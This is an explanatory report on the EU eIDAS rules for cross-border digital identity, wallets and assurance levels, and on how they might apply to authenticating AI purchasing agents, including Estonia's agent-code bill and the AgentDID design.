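# Cross-border digital identity rules as a model for authenticating AI agents

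## How digital identities are recognised across borders, and where AI agents come in

A digital identity is a set of data that a person or organisation can use to show who they are online. Many European countries issue one to their residents, as a chip in the identity card or as an app, and people use it to file a tax return or sign a contract. Cross-border recognition means that a service in one country accepts a digital identity from another. The European Union has the most developed law on this, the eIDAS Regulation (short for "electronic identification, authentication and trust services"), which was designed for people and companies. AI agents, software that buys and books things for somebody, now raise the same problem in a new form, because a business that receives an order from a stranger's agent has to decide whether to act on it.

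An issuer checks facts about someone and signs a digital statement of them, called a credential. A relying party accepts the credential and acts on it. When the Portuguese state issues an identity card, it is the issuer, and a bank that opens an account for the cardholder is the relying party. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014) defines a relying party broadly, as any natural person (a human being) or legal person (such as a company or public body) that relies on an electronic identification or a trust service, for example a certificate behind an electronic signature.

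Recognising an identity within one organisation is simple because the same employer issues the badge and controls the door. Two organisations that know each other can sign a contract to accept each other's logins, which engineers call identity federation. These contracts become impractical as the number of parties grows. The 27 EU countries would need 351 of them to cover every pair, and a business that sells to strangers cannot negotiate one with each new customer before the first order.

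A trust framework replaces those contracts with a single set of rules that members agree to or a legislature imposes. The rules set how carefully an issuer must check an applicant, how hard a credential must be to steal, whose credentials a relying party must accept, and who pays when something fails. An Austrian official can then accept a Portuguese identity without having to assess the Portuguese registry.

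### One login, two countries

Suppose a Portuguese citizen has moved to Vienna and wants to use an Austrian public service online. Every participating country runs a gateway, the eIDAS node, with one part that requests identifications from abroad (the connector) and one that answers requests from abroad (usually a proxy service). Austria has a central node, and according to oesterreich.gv.at's *Electronic identity (eID) of other EU Member States*, a guide on the Austrian government portal, a button marked "EU Login" leads to it. What happens next appears in descriptions by the European Commission and by WSO2, a maker of identity software:

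1. The citizen opens the Austrian service and clicks the button.
2. The service sends a request to the Austrian connector.
3. The connector shows a list of countries, and the citizen picks Portugal.
4. The connector creates a request in the common eIDAS format and sends it to the Portuguese proxy service.
5. The proxy service translates the request for the Portuguese identity provider. The citizen logs in there in the usual way, with the national eID. Some countries add a screen on which the citizen selects the data to release, or confirms that they are correct.
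6. The identity data go back to the proxy service, from there to Austria, and on to the service that asked.

The receiving service's software reads the citizen's data from the response and can use it to create a local account, as described in FIWARE's *Connecting IdM to a eIDAS node*, the manual for an open-source identity manager. The nodes keep the data confidential and unaltered in transit and ensure that each end is connected to a genuine counterpart, according to *Interoperability*, a page by Germany's information security office (BSI). Countries don't have to build all this from scratch, because the European Commission's *eIDAS Node Integration Package* includes sample software for both parts of the node.

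The Portuguese identity provider confirms the user's identity to the Portuguese node, which passes the confirmation to the Austrian node, which passes it to the Austrian service. The service accepts the confirmation without examining the Portuguese card. The law requires the service to accept it only if the Portuguese scheme is on a list that the Commission publishes and its assurance level, a grade of confidence in the claimed identity, is "substantial" or "high" and no lower than the level needed for the service. This article obliges only public sector bodies, not private companies, to accept foreign eIDs.

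### Credentials in the user's own hands

The newer route, the wallet, relies on public-key signatures instead of the nodes. The signer's software generates two matching numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. It computes a signature from a document and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has changed the document since. This works as long as it is impractical to calculate the private key from the public one. A signature establishes only which key signed. To find out whose key it is, the relying party needs a statement from an issuer that the key belongs to, say, a certain ministry, and a reason to accept the issuer's own key. The chain of issuers has to end at a trust anchor, an authority whose public key the relying party already accepts. Signatures can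 also be used for logging in. The relying party sends a new random number each time and the user's device signs it, so a recording of an earlier answer can't be reused.

A European Digital Identity Wallet is an application that lets users store credentials and present them directly. *Explaining eIDAS* (Rijo, 2026) divides the wallet's contents into identity data and attestations of attributes. Identity data come from the state or a body acting for it. Attestations are signed statements of attributes such as a qualification or a permission, and private bodies can issue them too. The user can share one item without the rest, such as proof of being over 18 without a date of birth.

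With a wallet, the citizen in Vienna would get the Austrian service's request on their phone, see who is asking for which data, and approve the request. The service would receive the data with the issuer's signature and check that signature itself. It must already have registered in Austria and declared which data it intends to request, and it may not ask for anything else.

With a wallet, Portugal takes no part in the transaction, as the legislators intended. The European Union's regulation forbids wallets from telling the issuers of attestations how people use those attestations. This leaves more work for the relying party, which must validate whatever it receives. When someone logs in through the nodes, the Portuguese system responds during the login, so a cancelled identity is rejected. But a credential can stay in a wallet after the fact it records is no longer true, so the relying party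 has to check whether the issuer has withdrawn it.

Both routes still need a person to act. The user either logs in with the national eID or reviews and approves a request on a phone, and the regulation requires users to present wallet data under their "sole control".

### From the 2014 Regulation to the wallet deadline

Before eIDAS, the EU had a 1999 directive on electronic signatures, which each country wrote into its own law differently. eIDAS replaced it with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The EU adopted the regulation on 23 July 2014, and most of it has applied since 1 July 2016. Since 29 September 2018, public bodies have had to recognise the listed eID schemes of other member states. According to Rijo, the Commission proposed an overhaul centred on the wallet in June 2021. The resulting Regulation 2024/1183 came into force on 20 May 2024.

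Each country must provide at least one wallet within 24 months of the date when the detailed rules that the Commission had to write afterwards take effect. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2981* (2024), which covers how to certify wallets, was one of the first of these rules and appeared on 4 December 2024. RIA's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide by Estonia's information system authority, gives 24 December 2024 as the date the first rules took effect, so the deadline is 24 December 2026. Public services that require electronic identification must accept wallets from then on, and banks, telecoms companies and certain other private firms must do so from the end of 2027.

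Almost every country will be late. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in mid-September that three of the 27 member states had delivered a wallet. Wallet company iGrant's tracker, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), also listed three in production on 26 October, with eight more in public pilots and 22 in closed ones, though it includes ten jurisdictions outside the EU. Even three may be too high, because the tracker notes that Denmark's app, which people can already use, lacks the full functions of an EU wallet. RIA wrote that three countries had applied for official approval by May and might have certified wallets by the end of the year.

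Certification is one of the things delaying countries. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was still consulting on a draft of the common certification scheme in April 2026, according to Interoperable Europe, a Commission portal. On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quoted a senior Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, as saying that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the Commission was still working on the certification requirements. Latvia now expects its wallet in the first half of 2027.

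Germany will miss the deadline by nine days. *D-You* (IT Finanzmagazin, 2026) gives 2 January 2027 as the start date for the state wallet, and *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’* (Liang, 2026) reports around 40 partners at launch. Estonia, often seen as a model for digital identity, opened its tender only in May 2026 and thought it could take about a year to sign a contract. The software is further along than the launches. *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* (Biometric Update) describes a Commission test event in late 2025 at which wallets from 11 member states took part in a programme of 1,260 tests.

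Anyone who wants to borrow from eIDAS for AI agents should consider its logins through national nodes separately from its wallet. The logins have been in compulsory use for eight years. The wallet looks like the better fit for software that carries its own credentials, but it has hardly been used in practice, even though the law governing it is detailed.

### An order from a stranger's agent

From here on, "AI agent" means software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions for someone without approval of each step. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Such agents already make purchases. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), a talk written for Nordic merchants, cites Meta's report that shopping was the most common use of its agent Muse, with purchases averaging over $200. It also cites Visa's announcement in July of live agent payments in Europe with more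 than 30 card issuers and merchants. Birch expects a growing share of the activity to be between businesses, with agents reordering stock or paying invoices.

The easiest way to put an agent to work is to give it the user's own login. The relying party checks, as usual, that whoever is logging in knows the password or controls the device. The agent passes this check, and the relying party cannot tell it from the user. It therefore cannot give the agent fewer permissions than the user, or block the agent without also blocking the user. If an order is later disputed, its records show the same name whether the user or the agent placed it.

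Lending a login to an agent also undermines the authentication check. The regulation defines strong user authentication as using at least two independent factors from different categories: something only the user knows, something only the user possesses, and something the user is. Once the agent has the password, the user is no longer the only one who knows it, but the check still succeeds.

eIDAS does not give an AI agent a way to log in as itself. The regulation defines electronic identification in terms of a natural person, a legal person, or a natural person who represents another person. These categories cover an employee acting for a company, but not software acting in the employee's place.

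The rest of this report uses the example of a Portuguese manufacturer with an AI purchasing agent. The agent finds that the firm is low on bearings, compares offers, and sends a €12,000 order to a German supplier that has never dealt with the firm. It asks to pay thirty days after delivery. The order includes a company name, a tax number and a delivery address, but a fraudster could have copied the name and number from a public register and given the address of a rented warehouse.

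Before shipping anything, the supplier would want answers to five questions:

1. Which firm is behind the agent? The supplier needs a legal person to invoice and, if it comes to that, to sue.
2. Is this the firm's agent? The firm may be real and know nothing of the order.
3. What may the agent do? Perhaps the firm lets it reorder bearings up to a fixed sum but not agree payment terms. A statement of such limits is a mandate.
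4. Is the authority still valid? The firm may have switched the agent off an hour ago.
5. Who pays if something is wrong? The candidates include the firm, the supplier, the agent's maker and whoever issued the credentials.

No law obliges the supplier to do this. Among private firms, very large online platforms must accept wallets if they require users to log in. From the end of 2027, so must all but small firms that a law or a contract already requires to use strong authentication online. A parts supplier will usually be neither. It will accept a Portuguese credential if that makes it safe to make a sale it would otherwise turn down. The manufacturer's agent must also check that the supplier exists and that the bank account on the invoice belongs to it.

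Birch gives merchants a shorter list of things to check: the agent's identity, the principal's identity, and whether the principal really asked for the purchase. That may be enough when the buyer pays immediately by card. A supplier that gives thirty days' credit is exposed for longer, so it also needs to ask whether the agent's authority has been withdrawn and who pays for errors. The card networks' registers of approved agents would not help much with the Portuguese order, which is on invoice and doesn't go through a card network. Birch welcomes the registers but points out that they are a solution for card payments and don't provide portable, legally recognised proof of who the principal is and what the principal has authorised. Birch also insists on establishing who the company is before looking at its agent. If the chain of authority begins with a shell company, the supplier has nobody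 to bill, even if the signature on the agent's credential is valid.

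## What the levels low, substantial and high require

The German supplier's first question was which firm is behind the agent. A credential can answer it, but credentials differ in how far a stranger can rely on them. One issuer may compare each applicant's face with a passport, while another accepts any document that looks right. eIDAS sorts credentials into three assurance levels, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1502* (2015) lists in an Annex what each level requires. The requirements cover four elements:

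- enrolment, which means registering an applicant and checking the claimed identity before issuing a credential
- management of the credential, from its design and delivery to its cancellation
- authentication, the proof at the moment of use that whoever presents the credential controls it
- management and organisation of the issuer and the other providers in the scheme

| | Low | Substantial | High |
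|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a person | Document appears valid; an official source knows that the identity exists | Issuer verifies that the applicant has the document and that it is genuine | As substantial, plus a photo or biometric document that an official source confirms, and a comparison of the applicant's face or another physical feature |
| Evidence for a company | Recognised evidence that appears valid | Name, legal form and any registration number; issuer checks that the evidence is genuine or that a register lists the company | As substantial, plus a unique national identifier and confirmation by an official source |
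| Authentication factors | At least one | At least two, from different categories | At least two, from different categories |
| Protection against copying | No specific requirement | No specific requirement | Must withstand copying and tampering by attackers with high attack potential |
| Login | Check of the credential and its validity | As low, with a proof that changes each time | As substantial |
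| Login must resist attackers with | Enhanced-basic attack potential | Moderate attack potential | High attack potential |
| Audit | Internal | Independent, internal or external | Independent and external |

### Enrolling people and companies

At every level, the issuer must tell applicants about the terms of use and recommended security precautions, and collect the data needed to check their identity. The levels differ in how much the issuer may assume. At low, it may assume that the applicant has a genuine, recognised identity document if an authoritative source, such as a population register, confirms that the identity exists. According to *Guidance for the application of the levels of assurance*, the official guide to the Annex, an issuer at this level only has to check the document for faults such as missing pages, the wrong paper or spelling mistakes.

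At the substantial level, the issuer must verify that the applicant has an identity document, check that it is genuine (for example, by inspecting holograms and watermarks) and guard against lost, stolen or revoked documents. At the high level, it must also confirm with an authoritative source that a photo or biometric document is valid, and compare the applicant's face or another physical feature with that source.

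An issuer can skip these checks if another organization, such as a bank or tax office, has already identified the person and an accredited assessor confirms that its procedure was equivalent. The issuer can also rely on an existing credential of the same level or higher. This saves people a second trip to an office, but any mistake in the first check carries over into every credential based on it.

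An issuer can't identify a company by comparing faces, so a company's enrolment depends on registers. At low, the register can be one that the company joined voluntarily. At substantial, if the issuer uses a register to confirm that the company exists, it must be a register that the company has to be in to operate in its sector. At high, the evidence must include a unique national identifier, and the issuer must confirm with an authoritative source that the evidence is valid. A company can't be enrolled at any level if an authoritative source records that it is barred from acting, for example because it has been dissolved.

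For the Portuguese manufacturer, level high therefore depends on a correct register entry. Separate rules on representation determine whether the employee who applies has authority to act for the firm. The guidance lists commercial registers and registers of associations as possible evidence but has no commentary on most of the company provisions.

### The credential and the login

The low level requires only one authentication factor, such as a password. The substantial and high levels require two factors from different categories, such as a smart card and the PIN that unlocks it. A password and a PIN would not qualify, because the holder knows both. A factor based on what the user "is" must be a physical attribute of a natural person, such as a fingerprint.

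At level high, the credential must also withstand copying and tampering. One way is to keep the private key in hardware from which nobody can extract it. The holder must also be able to protect the credential reliably against use by others. The guidance gives the example of a private key that no machine process can use without the user's active consent, such as entering a PIN. That example is hard to reconcile with handing the key to an AI agent.

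Delivery requirements also get stricter. At low, the issuer can send an activation code by ordinary post to a verified address. At high, the user has to activate the credential in a step that confirms it reached the right person, and the guidance doesn't allow one employee to handle both registration and issuance.

The rules on suspending and revoking credentials are the same at all three levels. The issuer must be able to do both "in a timely and effective manner", but the European Commission's Annex sets no maximum delay. A supplier therefore can't use the level to determine whether a firm switched off its agent an hour ago.

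When the holder logs in, the system must verify the credential before it releases any identity data. At the levels substantial and high, it must do so through dynamic authentication, in which the proof changes each time, as with the signed random numbers described earlier. Using two factors does not guarantee this, because an attacker who records the data from a PIN and a fingerprint, for example, may be able to replay both.

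The fourth element covers the organisations behind the credential, which must be public authorities or recognised legal entities, manage information security, keep records and show that they could pay damages, for example through insurance. Schemes not based on national law also need a plan for closing down. Most of these rules are the same at every level, and the main difference is who carries out the audit.

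### How strong an attacker the login must resist

The terms "enhanced-basic", "moderate" and "high" come from ISO/IEC 15408 and ISO/IEC 18045, international standards for evaluating the security of IT products. Attack potential is the effort that an attack takes, expressed in terms of the attacker's expertise, resources and motivation. The *Guidance for the application of the levels of assurance* advises evaluators to consider five things:

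- the time needed to prepare and carry out the attack
- general technical expertise
- inside knowledge of the particular system
- the window of opportunity, for example whether the attacker can work offline
- the cost and availability of equipment

Trying common passwords on a login page takes very little of any of these. Extracting a key from a well-protected chip may take a specialist, a laboratory and a stolen card whose owner has not yet reported it. A login reaches a given level if an attacker with the corresponding potential is highly unlikely to defeat it by guessing, eavesdropping, or replaying or manipulating messages.

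Evaluators have to look at the whole login. A smart card may protect its key perfectly and still fall short of the level high if the protocol between the card and the service can be manipulated. A one-time code is only as secure as the channel that carries it. The guidance also recommends considering whether an attack works against one user or against all of them at once.

The level reflects only how technically difficult an attack is, so fear of prosecution does not count towards it. A service can still consider that fear in its own risk analysis. When attack tools get cheaper, a login or identity check can fall below its old level even though nobody has changed it. The guidance warns of this for video identity checks, where AI can now alter a face in real time, and says issuers should keep re-evaluating their countermeasures. Attacks of this kind on video checks often need a large initial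 investment in software, but attackers can then repeat them at scale.

### The weakest element sets the level

Article 1(4) of the European Commission's 2015 regulation requires a credential to meet every element listed for a level in order to claim that level, unless the Annex provides otherwise. (It does so where it offers alternative routes, as in enrolment.) Meeting a stricter requirement counts as meeting the milder one below it. With low as 1, substantial as 2 and high as 3, the rule amounts to a minimum:

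overall level = min(enrolment, credential management, authentication, organisation)

Suppose an issuer meets every applicant in person, checks each passport against the passport register and compares each face with the photo. External auditors inspect the whole operation every year. The issuer then gives each user only a password. Enrolment and organisation can reach high. Credential management is low because there is only one factor, and authentication is low because the password is the same at every login. The lowest of the four ratings sets the overall level, so the credential is low. Public bodies in other countries may accept it but don't have to.

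An issuer that only glanced at a plausible document would have reached the same level for much less money. This seemingly harsh result reflects how an attacker would proceed. Someone who tricks a user into typing the password on a fake website never faces the passport check, and then appears to the relying party under a carefully verified name.

If the issuer added an app that generates one-time codes, credential management and authentication could both rise to 2, and the credential would reach the level substantial. The face comparison would still exceed what that level requires. To make full use of the comparison, the issuer would have to provide a credential that withstands copying and a login that resists attackers with high attack potential.

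The United States had a similar mismatch inside its own scale. Its older guidelines combined identity checks and logins in four levels. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) that the second level amounted to a moderately careful identity check with only a password to protect the account. It called such systems "either out of compliance or just insecure". eIDAS avoids that combination by requiring two factors at substantial, so a single scale can work if its levels are well designed, although NIST gave up its own.

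### One scale or three

The current US guidelines, SP 800-63-4 (2025), grade three things separately, each from 1 to 3.

The identity assurance level (IAL) indicates how sure a service can be that an applicant's claimed real-life identity is theirs. Under NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, one piece of evidence is enough for IAL1, and automated face comparison is optional. For IAL3, the applicant must appear on site before a trained agent, who may join by video if the applicant uses a kiosk the provider controls. The provider also keeps a biometric sample.

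The authentication assurance level (AAL) is a measure of how sure a service can be that the person logging in is the one who registered. According to NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, a password is enough for AAL1. AAL2 requires two factors, and the service must offer at least one option that resists phishing, the theft of logins through fake websites. At AAL3, the user must log in with a method that resists phishing and uses a private key that cannot leave its device.

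The federation assurance level (FAL) covers the message one organisation sends another to confirm who has logged in. At FAL2, NIST requires each message to be for a single relying party and the two organisations to have an agreement in advance. At FAL3, the user must also prove control of a key or a registered device, so a thief cannot log in with a stolen message alone. eIDAS has no such scale, and its separate interoperability rules cover the messages between national nodes.

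Separate scales preserve information that the minimum rule discards. Under the US system, the issuer with the passport checks and the password could report a high IAL and a low AAL, if it met the detailed requirements. A relying party could then use the identity check and add a stronger login of its own. NIST also wanted agencies to be able to offer strong logins without collecting identity data they don't need, which the old combined levels had made impossible. An online support group, for instance, may need to keep intruders out of its members' accounts without knowing anyone's name. Under eIDAS, a credential with no identity check would not reach even level low. EU wallets let users appear under a pseudonym, but only after the state has identified them at level high.

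The drawback of separate scales is that combinations of levels have no natural order. Whether IAL3 with AAL2 is better than IAL2 with AAL3 depends on what the service does. The EU's duty to accept foreign credentials depends on comparing levels, which is easy on a single scale. A law built on three scales would have to set a minimum on each.

In the US system, each service chooses its own levels. NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* sets out five steps: describe the service, assess the harm an intruder could do, choose initial levels, adapt them, and keep monitoring the results. The final levels need not match. A service may replace a standard control with another that addresses the same risk, and a provider that deviates from the standard must document this for its customers. Two providers that offer IAL2 may therefore use somewhat different controls, and a relying party has to read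 their documents to find out. A tax authority can reasonably do this work, but it is a lot to ask of a bearings supplier for one €12,000 order.

The US guidelines have another gap for such an order, because NIST uses "person" only for natural persons and does not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication. The EU Annex at least has rules for enrolling the company that would receive the invoice.

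### Opening a wallet with a substantial credential

NIST requires an in-person visit for its highest identity level, whereas the EU now has detailed rules for reaching level high remotely. EU digital identity wallets must meet level high. Someone with a high-level eID can use it to open a wallet without another identity check, but a substantial-level eID is not enough by itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/798* (2026), adopted on 7 April, sets the conditions for completing the remaining checks remotely.

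The user first logs in with the substantial credential. The state must have notified this credential to the Commission, or an accredited assessor must have confirmed its level. The user then goes through a second identity check. In one version, the system reads the photo from the chip of a passport or identity card by near-field communication, the short-range radio link used in contactless payments. It verifies that the chip is authentic and compares the photo with the user's face, with or without a human operator. In the other version, the system compares the user's face with an image captured during an earlier check that was strict enough.

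The rule excludes credentials whose issuer originally relied on an automated comparison of face images. The recitals give no reason, but a likely one is that both checks could then fail in the same way. A fake face that got past the software at the first enrolment might also get past similar software at the second, so the extra check would add less assurance than it seems to.

This procedure is compatible with the minimum rule because it raises only the enrolment element. The European Union's regulation also requires the wallet itself to meet level high for credential management and authentication, and the wallet does not reuse the old credential's login. The password issuer from the example could not raise its product's level in the same way, since another face check would not make the password more secure.

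It is less certain that the combination is equivalent to level high. The European Commission took the technical requirements from a European standard, ETSI TS 119 461, which has its own grades of identity proofing, "baseline" and "extended". The extra check raises the user from baseline to extended. The Commission acknowledges that nobody has shown these grades to be equivalent to the eIDAS levels, and instead treats the requirements as a way to implement the 2015 rules. The committee that advises on such acts delivered no opinion within its deadline.

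Relying parties may also have their own obligations. Biometric Update's *EU publishes implementing act for remote EUDI Wallet onboarding* cites an analysis by payments adviser Roberto Garavaglia, who argues that the act does not automatically make the wallet sufficient for checks under anti-money-laundering law.

### What a level measures

The European Union's regulation defines the levels as degrees of confidence in "the claimed or asserted identity of a person". The controls for each level are meant to reduce or prevent the misuse and alteration of that identity. They do not check the person's honesty, solvency or competence, so a con artist with a genuine passport can obtain a high-level credential in their own name.

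The same is true of companies. A properly registered shell company can meet the company requirements at level high, because the issuer doesn't have to check its assets, its staff or whether it pays its bills. The German supplier would learn from the credential whom to invoice and whom to sue, which makes fraud riskier for the people behind the company. It would still need a credit check to find out whether the company is likely to pay the €12,000. The credential would also remain valid, at the same level, if the agent misread the stock figures and ordered ten times too many bearings.

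## Enrolling an AI agent

An issuer can enrol the Portuguese manufacturer at level high because the firm was already in the commercial register when it applied. The firm's purchasing agent is not in any such register, because nobody records the creation of software the way a state records a birth. Anyone with access to the agent's files can also make an exact copy in seconds, so the issuer has to decide what it is identifying before it checks anything.

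The entity being enrolled could be the model, the trained AI system that does the reasoning, which the manufacturer probably rents from another company. It could be the configured software, meaning the model together with the manufacturer's instructions and tools, such as the stock database and the ordering system. A third option is one running copy of that software, though the manufacturer may start several copies when busy. The fourth option is the owner.

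| What the issuer identifies | Evidence it could examine | Change that would make the credential false | Source that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer's statement; a test of the agent's output; for a downloaded model, a fingerprint of its files | Owner switches models, or the developer updates the model under the same name | Developer, if it runs the model on its own servers |
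| Configured software | Fingerprint of the instructions and settings; test calls to the tools | Any edit to the instructions; a new or missing tool | Owner, or the company that hosts the agent |
| Running copy | A key that only this copy holds; the host's records | The copy stops, or its key moves to another copy | Host |
| Owner | Register entry and national identifier | The firm dissolves or sells the agent | Commercial register |

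The German supplier would learn very little about the order from a credential for the model. Thousands of firms may use the same model, and the supplier can't send the invoice to the model's developer. If the manufacturer runs a downloaded model on its own machines, nobody outside the firm knows for certain which model it is using.

A fingerprint, a short number that software computes from a file, identifies the configured software almost too precisely. If an employee raises the reorder threshold from 200 bearings to 250, the fingerprint no longer matches, even though the change does not matter to the supplier. An issuer could ignore small edits, but it would have to decide which edits are small, and changing one line of instructions can alter an agent's behaviour more than a new model does. The applicant knows the most about the configuration, but an issuer that relied on that knowledge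 would be letting the applicant vouch for its own agent.

A credential for a running copy might last only minutes. The host could issue one automatically each time a copy starts, which would help trace an error later, but the supplier would never deal with the same copy twice.

Only the owner has a public record that changes slowly and that somebody else maintains. But a credential that identifies only the owner brings back the borrowed-login problem, because the supplier can't tell whether an employee or a program placed the order.

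### What eIDAS lets an issuer identify

The definitions in Article 3 of the European Union's regulation rule out an eID for an agent. Electronic identification covers only natural and legal persons and their human representatives, and it relies on "person identification data" about them. An "electronic identification means", the legal term for something like an eID card or app, must contain such data. A government could put an AI agent's details on a secure chip card, but the card would not meet this definition. The wallet is also an electronic identification means, and its user is a natural or legal person. Signing is similarly restricted, since a signatory is a natural person and the creator of an electronic seal, the company equivalent of a signature, is a legal person.

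An AI agent could enroll as a legal person if a country gave it legal personality. None of the three designs below depends on that.

Attestations of attributes are less restrictive. Under Article 3(43), an attribute can be, for example, a quality or a permission, and it can belong to a person or to "an object". Private bodies may issue attestations, so on this reading a testing laboratory could examine the purchasing agent and sign a statement about its model or tools.

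Whether software is an "object" is uncertain, because Article 3 doesn't define the word. It seems more natural to include software, since the definition covers only persons and objects and doesn't restrict objects to things one can touch. But one could argue that the European Union's legislators would have mentioned software here if they had meant it, because they chose a different word, "product", for hardware or software used to provide identification and trust services. An issuer can avoid the question by attesting a characteristic of the manufacturer instead, namely that the firm operates a purchasing agent with a certain public key. The manufacturer is a legal person, so this fits the definition even if software is not an object.

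Even on the broad reading, an attestation would not make the agent a credential holder. The wallet presents attestations under the sole control of its user, so an attestation about the agent would be held in the manufacturer's wallet. The levels low, substantial and high wouldn't apply to it either, since they measure confidence in a person's identity. Under Article 2(3), the regulation does not affect the law on the conclusion and validity of contracts, so an attestation can't determine whether the agent's order binds the firm.

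The issuer would also need a source to check its facts against. The European Union's regulation calls a primary source of attributes an "authentic source", and the definition again includes attributes of objects. A private entity may run one. A model's developer could perhaps qualify as the source for which model ran on its servers, and a host for which copies were active. No such source exists yet for most other facts about agents, though Estonia plans to create one for a single fact.

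### Estonia's code for the owner's machines

In June 2026, Estonia announced that it would create digital identities for AI agents. An agent could act for a person, a company or another organisation with limited powers, such as viewing data or working within a financial limit (Government of Estonia, *Prime Minister Michal*, 2026). In *Built for Delegation*, a personal essay rather than a statement of government policy, Ilves (2026) writes that the aim is to extend what Estonia already does when one person acts for another, not to give agents new rights or legal personality. Ilves was responding to a Bloomberg headline about legal rights for AI bots.

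Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code, which state registers, banks and pharmacies use to label their records. The code is not secret, and knowing it doesn't let anyone log in. An accountant who files a company's taxes logs in as themselves, and the tax authority's system has a record of which rights the company has granted them. Ilves counts more than 191 separate permissions for tax and customs reporting alone. Software can prepare the same tax return, but it has no code of its own, so the company can't grant it any permissions. It has to work under the owner's login, so the tax authority sees only the owner.

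The plan would fill this gap with what Ilves calls a linked machine identity. The agent's owner requests a second code in the same format as a personal code but from a visibly different series, probably starting with 9. A separate register holds the code and links it to the owner, who can then grant it rights in the same way they would grant them to an accountant.

Ilves describes the code as a digital twin of the owner, who can link one or more agents to it. The code doesn't identify any particular software. The essay takes up an argument by Taavi Kotka, an Estonian technologist, that people may run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day and need one separate identity to entrust to all of them.

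This works around the lack of sources because the state itself creates the link between code and owner, so its register can confirm it. The entry also stays accurate when the owner switches models. But a relying party learns nothing about the software. If two agents share a code and one starts placing nonsensical orders, a supplier can't tell from the code alone which one it was, and blocking the code also blocks the agent that works.

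The plan has shrunk since June. The economy ministry's draft law had a 12-day consultation and drew criticism from practitioners, state bodies and lawyers, according to the Estonian business paper Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026). By late October, the plan was to start with individuals only, who could register one agent each, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). That limit is hard to reconcile with one identity for dozens of agents. The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, gave an explanation of the codes that was closer to Ilves's. She said they would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but would not give agents identities of their own.

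Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's e-government, sent 11 pages of comments on the draft, calling it incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous if adopted as written. The company's development manager, Arne Ansper, told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that registration alone would not make an agent secure, and that its logins and signatures would have to be about as secure as those made with an Estonian ID card. Otherwise, users who gave a weakly protected agent broad authority could lower the security of the whole system. The same principle underlies the eIDAS minimum rule, under which a flawless register entry can't compensate for a poor login. Daily Baltic reports that no ministry had approved the draft by the deadline.

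Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November. It would amend the Public Information Act so that people can register an agent code, according to Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026). According to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), the stated purpose is to make clear whether a person or their agent has acted and to ensure that the agent's actions are safe, controllable and linked to a specific person. Supporters called the proposal a bold step, while critics called it a PR stunt. The bill has no legal force unless parliament passes it. Separately, the Estonian Information System Authority has begun technical work through *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, a project to prepare public services to check agents' authority and trace their actions.

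Even if the manufacturer were Estonian, it could not enrol its purchasing agent under the October version, because companies can't register. An employee might register the agent personally, but the code would then lead the supplier to that employee instead of the company buying the bearings. Under the June version, the manufacturer would request a code, the register would link it to the company's registration number, and the supplier would receive an order under a number that visibly belongs to a machine. The supplier would need access to the register to find out whose machine it is. Daily Baltic mentions only that authorities could check the register, so the supplier, a German parts dealer, may not have that access.

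### AgentDID and the test of the software

Estonia's register would not examine the agent at all. A research design from China does the reverse and puts the software through a series of tests. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, use decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a web standard for identifiers that people and organisations can create without a central registration authority. AgentDID keeps them on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation runs. Enrolment has eight steps:

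1. The agent's controller, whoever sets it up and manages it, generates two pairs of keys. An administrative key can change the agent's entry on the blockchain, and an operational key lets the agent sign messages without touching the administrative one.
2. The controller registers an identifier for the agent, together with both public keys.
3. The agent sends the issuer a list of claims about itself and signs it.
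4. The issuer verifies the controller through a trusted registry or through an identifier on a website whose ownership it can check. It also obtains a signed statement that the controller is in charge of this agent.
5. The issuer tests whether the agent uses the model it claims to use.
6. It sends test queries to each tool on the list to find out whether the tool is available and the agent calls it correctly.
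7. It runs standard benchmarks and records the scores with a link to the full report.
8. It checks claims about legal compliance, for example with data protection rules, if it has the qualifications to do so. It then signs credentials for the claims it has confirmed.

The model test uses a watermark, a hidden pattern in the text a model produces. The model's developer embeds the pattern using a secret parameter and publishes a different parameter for detecting it. The issuer sends the agent a new prompt and runs the detector on the answer. If the detector finds the pattern, the issuer accepts the claim.

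Xu and colleagues tested the system on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain. Delays were a matter of seconds, and blockchain fees stayed below one US dollar, so the cost of an identifier and its credentials would hardly be an obstacle. These measurements don't show how often an issuer would catch an agent that lies about its model.

The paper relies on a mathematical proof that an attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting an honest verifier to accept a false identity or a false state. The proof assumes that controllers and issuers do their jobs correctly, that nobody can forge the signatures and that the watermark is secure. These are normal assumptions in cryptography, except perhaps the one about controllers, who may have a reason to cheat.

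A manufacturer could claim to use an expensive model but forward only the issuer's prompt to it and run everything else on a cheap one. The watermark in the answer and all the signatures would still be genuine. Xu and colleagues treat the model as a fixed attribute that the issuer has already established. Their checks for when two agents meet test only whether the agent is ready for the task and has kept track of the conversation. The issuer's test also works only if the developer watermarks its model's output and publishes the means to detect the watermark.

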